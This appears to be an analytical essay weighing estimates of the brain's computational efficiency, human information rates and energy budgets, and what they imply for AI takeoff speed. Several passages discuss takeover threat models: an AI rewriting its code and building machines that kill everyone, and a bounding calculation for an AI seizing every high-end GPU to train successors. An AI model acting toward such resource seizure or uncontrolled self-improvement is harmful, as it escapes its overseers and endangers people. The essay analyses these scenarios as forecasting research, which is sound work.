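Angle writes for Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high data rates. He treats every combination of positions as equally likely, but real postures are highly predictable from one tenth of a second to the next. Zheng and Meister avoided this mistake by counting one bit for each typed character instead of the four or five that a random letter would carry.

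In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second about which face to turn. Turning it requires precise finger control, but practised movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism handle this. The figure of 10 bits a second measures only the choices. Meister agrees that his examples mostly involve conscious activity. He told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that much faster unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he knows of no case that demonstrates it.

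The dispute affects estimates of how well the brain uses its memory. Zheng and Meister estimate that synapses could store about 50 terabytes. Someone who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Adding everything in the genome brings the total to about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the capacity. Cannell instead counts everything the senses take in, after compression, and gets about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime. This is close to his estimate of what the synapses can hold, and he thinks the match is probably not a coincidence.

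Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious experience adds very little information to the brain. When researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, the animals' visual cortex adapted to a world in which the orientations of edges covered about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But the example covers only one statistic of the kittens' surroundings, and learning a skill such as riding a bicycle must also store information that no test of typing or memory measures. Cannell's figure is probably too high, because people forget most of what they see. The true amount probably lies between the two estimates, which differ by a factor of about 30,000.

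Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain's spare storage may be useful too, because it leaves room for simple learning rules that store information inefficiently but may be the only kind that cells can carry out.

### Differences between people

If people whose brains have the same size and energy supply differ widely in ability, the typical brain cannot be getting the most out of its hardware. Brain size seems to account for only 11% to 16% of the variation in cognitive ability, based on the correlations that Bostrom and his co-authors give. The assumption of equal energy supply is less certain, because brains of the same size may use different amounts of power.

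People differ widely in how well they perform some tasks. The New York Times describes a study of 168,000 typists who averaged 51 words a minute, though a small fraction typed 120 or more. Frank found that children's acceleration in learning words varied with a standard deviation of at least 3.2. If it is 3.2, then each time a child one standard deviation above average doubles in age, their odds of saying a word are multiplied by a factor about nine times the average child's (2^3.2 ≈ 9).

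These differences may have causes other than how well each brain uses its hardware. Frank estimates that children get anywhere from 100,000 to a million words of input a month, so some have far more to learn from. He also warns that most children's records are too sparse to estimate their individual acceleration reliably. Illness and injury leave some brains below their potential, so people would differ even if every healthy brain were near its limit. Someone who excels at one skill may have given up something else, so the best scores on separate tests do not show that one brain could achieve them all.

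The argument also doesn't establish how far the limit is above the most able people. Exceptional people show that human hardware can support their level of ability, but nobody can infer from them what a redesigned brain could do.

Memory contests come closer to separating the effect of method from that of hardware, because competitors have ordinary human brains but train in a special technique. Zheng and Meister describe how competitors imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and placing each item along the route. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, which few untrained people could do even in several minutes. But the champion still took in just 18 bits a second, less than half the rate at which ordinary speech conveys information.

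## What an efficient brain would imply for machine intelligence

Cannell used his estimates of the brain's efficiency to forecast a slow takeoff once machines match people. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The brain is close to the practical limit for computing hardware.
2. A machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a brain.
3. Engineers will therefore have used up most of the possible hardware improvement by the time such machines exist.
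4. Machine intelligence will therefore grow slowly from then on.

Cannell mainly argues that the brain is near the limit. His case is strongest for conventional hardware, where on his assumptions a synapse uses about ten times the minimum energy for its arithmetic. Other estimates leave more room for improvement. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. He estimates that a conventional computer would need at least about 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a low-precision operation, a thousand times less. Even so, he concludes that such computers would need a lot of energy to go far beyond human performance.

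The claim about computation looks reasonable for training but not for running a trained model. Cannell estimated in 2023 that a brain performs the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in its first 30 years, and guessed that OpenAI had used about 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. But running a trained model can take very little computation. Kimi K2.6 performs about 64 billion operations per token, so at the speed of human speech it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations a second. Carlsmith's range for signals arriving at synapses is 50 to 5,000 times higher. A brain does much more than talk, and Kimi can't do everything a person can, so the ratio for equal ability is unknown.

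Even if both claims were true, hardware could still have much room to improve when machines reach human-level intelligence, because engineers may match the brain's ability before they match its efficiency. Suppose the brain is as efficient as a computer can be, and the first human-level machine runs on chips a thousand times less efficient. Engineers could still improve those chips a thousandfold, which would take about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years.

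### Power budgets measured in brains

The main objection to the forecast is that efficiency per watt does not limit total ability, because a company can build a larger machine and buy more electricity. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the commenter habryka wrote that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". Another commenter, Vaniver, had earlier compared brains with birds, which may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, although the jet is faster and carries more passengers.

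Cannell gives a formula that shows how much the objection matters. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), he proposes that a machine's total intelligence is limited by something like

I = a × min(e × E, c × M)

Here a is the intelligence gained per operation, e the operations per joule, E the energy available, c the operations per dollar and M the money available. Whichever runs out first, energy or money, sets the limit. An efficient brain suggests a ceiling for e, but the other four can still grow. The formula is only a sketch, because nobody can measure intelligence in these units, and test scores usually rise with the logarithm of computation rather than in proportion to it.

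A large power station produces a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million human brains use. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. All living human brains together use roughly 160 gigawatts. The last column below shows how many human-level minds the same power would support if the hardware were a thousand times less efficient than a brain.

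| | Power | Equivalent in brains | Minds on hardware 1,000 times less efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large power station | 1 GW | 50 million | 50,000 |
| All data centres, 2025 average | 55 GW | 2.8 billion | 2.8 million |
| All living human brains | 160 GW | 8 billion | 8 million |

If one multiplication is equivalent to one synaptic signal, an AI chip uses between 0.7 and 70 times as much energy as the brain, so a thousandfold penalty is pessimistic. Even with that penalty, each mind would draw 20 kilowatts, and one power station would support 50,000 of them, over ten times the staff of Greenblatt's imaginary NormalCorp. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each mind would cost $2 an hour, or about $17,500 for a year without breaks. Chips and buildings would cost extra, and data centres also have to run everything else on the internet, so these figures show only that electricity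 need not be the obstacle.

But more power does not automatically produce a better mind. Cannell pointed out in 2022 that a thousand times more GPUs would run a thousand times more copies of a brain-sized network, each no faster than before. A factory full of such copies would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if it organised its work well. We can't tell from efficiency figures whether a single network the size of a factory would think better than a brain-sized one.

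The gap between humans and chimpanzees is a reason to doubt that efficiency limits ability at all. Another commenter on Cannell's follow-up asked why his argument did not also prove that humans could never have far surpassed chimpanzees. Natural selection had presumably made chimpanzee brains efficient too, yet humans, with larger brains of the same general kind, went on to build cities. Cannell answered that language let people pool what they learned, a transition he thinks can happen only once. He may be right, but then his case for slow growth rests on a theory about language and culture and has little to do with how much energy a synapse uses.

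### What Cannell was arguing against

Cannell accepts much of this. He has said that AI will obviously become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on much more power. In 2022 he suggested that the world's power supply might one day support a trillion brain-scale minds. He also agrees that energy is not an especially tight limit on the first human-level machines, though he thinks it is for a superintelligence.

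His reason is that a machine able to overpower humanity must, almost by definition, out-think it. If that meant matching all human brains combined, a machine as efficient as a brain would need 160 gigawatts. One a thousand times less efficient would need 160 terawatts, about 45 times the world's average electricity output of roughly 3.5 terawatts. But humanity rarely applies more than a tiny fraction of its brains to any one contest, so a machine could probably win many contests with far less power.

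He also argued that no one could have built habryka's factory at the time. A gigawatt would run about a million GPUs, and he estimated that a data centre of that size would cost over $100 billion. He also estimated that Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs for businesses a year, so production would have to grow about tenfold. This estimate was rough, since his follow-up puts the output at a few hundred thousand. Habryka replied that the shortage was of chips and better algorithms, not of energy.

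Cannell wanted to refute a narrower scenario than the one in the argument about factories. As he describes Yudkowsky's view, an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more capable within hours or days, and then builds microscopic machines that kill everyone. The AI has no time to wait for new chips, so the improvement must come from better software on existing hardware.

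Cannell's follow-up estimates how fast this could go. It assumes that the AI takes over every high-end GPU in the world, at most a million, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of about 10²⁶ operations a day. He estimates that training a human-level machine takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times more.

If the human level takes 10²⁶ operations, the next level takes 10²⁷, or about 12 days. If the human level takes only 10²⁴, the AI could finish two more levels in a day and a half, and a third in another 12 days. Cannell says it could perhaps reach three levels in a week, which is slightly more than his figures allow. In practice the AI would probably need much longer, because it would have to seize or rent the GPUs and train efficiently across machines scattered around the world. Cannell estimated that only about a tenth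 of the GPUs were available to rent.

This is a useful bound on the kind of explosion in which each improvement requires training a new model from scratch. One commenter instead expected AI researchers to mostly adjust and combine existing models, with only occasional large training runs. The bound also loosens as the supply of chips grows. With ten times as many GPUs, the 12-day step would take just over a day.

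### Better methods, more chips or new hardware

Critics in the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argued that Cannell had to rule out every route to rapid growth, because an AI needed only one. They said it could improve its software, obtain more chips, or develop new hardware such as reversible logic, optical connections or computers grown from brain tissue. Cannell replied that more chips and new hardware take time.

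The critics are right that any of the three could take machines well beyond the human level. Only better software could do so within days, because chip factories take years to build. Takahashi adds that developing a new kind of hardware requires physical experiments, which an intelligent machine can't speed up at will. He distinguishes an "outward" intelligence explosion, in which a machine gathers more resources, from an "inward" one, in which it improves its own hardware. If the brain is near the physical limit, machines would have limited room for inward growth but could still grow outward.

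Cannell's case against a sudden leap in software relies on the history of video games. Each new console let programmers write better games, but within a few years they had found nearly everything the machine could do, and no programmer could make a modern game engine run on a 1970s Atari. He thinks neural networks are similarly close to the best general method, because evolution and human researchers both arrived at them. But a console game is a much narrower problem than intelligence, and agreement on a general method still leaves much room for improvement within it. Cannell mentions in a footnote that he has found possible improvements of "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude, but he believes developers will need most of these just to reach powerful general AI. If he is wrong about that, software could provide about as much growth as a thousandfold improvement in chips.

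Forecasters usually count these sources of growth together. *Pathways to short TAI timelines* attributes past growth in effective computing power to denser chips, more efficient hardware, better algorithms and more investment. A physical limit on conventional chips would slow the first two without directly affecting the others, although sceptics expect shortages of data, money and electricity to slow the others as well. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* models AI systems that take over parts of hardware and software research before they can do everything a person can. Its best guess is that full human-level AI takes 10,000 times more effective computing power to train than AI that can readily do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, by economic value. On this model, AI would speed up research before it reached human level, so engineers could not wait until then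 to find out whether progress was slowing. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic fits this speed-up better than a slowdown.

### The proofs of 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had done things that almost no person can do, on hardware that was, by most estimates, still less efficient than a brain. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down even when the motion starts out smooth. The question had been open for about 90 years. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents solved it in 88 hours.

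If all 10,000 ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 of a person's working years. Even at 20 kilowatts each, they would have drawn 200 megawatts, a fifth of the output of one large power station. OpenAI got this result by using far more power than any brain uses, without needing chips more efficient than neurons.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved it in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. The proof needed nothing like the hardware in Bostrom's 2014 book, which imagined an AI turning the solar system into a computer to work on this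 problem.

These results are evidence against the idea that hardware must be as efficient as the brain before machines can match or exceed human ability. They therefore weaken the case that little room for hardware improvement will remain once machines reach that level. They don't help determine whether the brain is near the physical limit, because a mathematical proof is not evidence about the least energy a synapse could use. They are also poor evidence of how much computation general intelligence needs. As Williams notes, the ability to solve hard mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

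It is also unclear how far the proofs exceed what people could do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Hours after his announcement, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If that draft is correct, the problem was within human reach, and the main difference was how soon the answer came. The Navier–Stokes agents had some help too. According to Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI started them after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the famous problems. It is easier to commit resources to a problem that seems close to being solved.

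### Cannell's forecasts of cost and pace

In 2022, Cannell estimated that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model for about $1 million, using 1,000 GPUs for a month or less. The model would run as a population of about 1,000 minds, each drawing a kilowatt or less. Nobody has those secrets, so the estimate remains untested. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the GPUs would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a month, about a quarter of his later guess for GPT-4's training compute. Actual progress has cost far more than $1 million. Williams's newsletter reported that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem alone.

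He was wrong about speed, at least for the models developers later built. He expected clusters of GPUs to run brain-sized networks at about the speed of a brain, and in 2023 he estimated that people think at about 10 tokens a second. By that measure, the Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol runs 75 times faster than a person. One reason is that much smaller networks turned out to be good enough for many kinds of work.

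His forecast of the pace of progress has held up better. In 2023 he expected smooth but transformative progress leading to a "singularity" in about 2048, with no sudden leap by a single AI. No AI has made itself vastly more capable in a few days. But progress in mathematics has been faster than most experts expected. Six months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced the first solution by a language model to even a moderately famous open problem. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

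One of Cannell's forecasts is still years from its due date. He calculated that Nvidia's 2021 output of chips equalled about 5 million brains, and expected the world's GPUs to overtake all human brains in about a decade, with output growing by 200% a year. It would take about a decade if output doubled every year, but 200% growth strictly means tripling, which would bring the date forward to about 2028.
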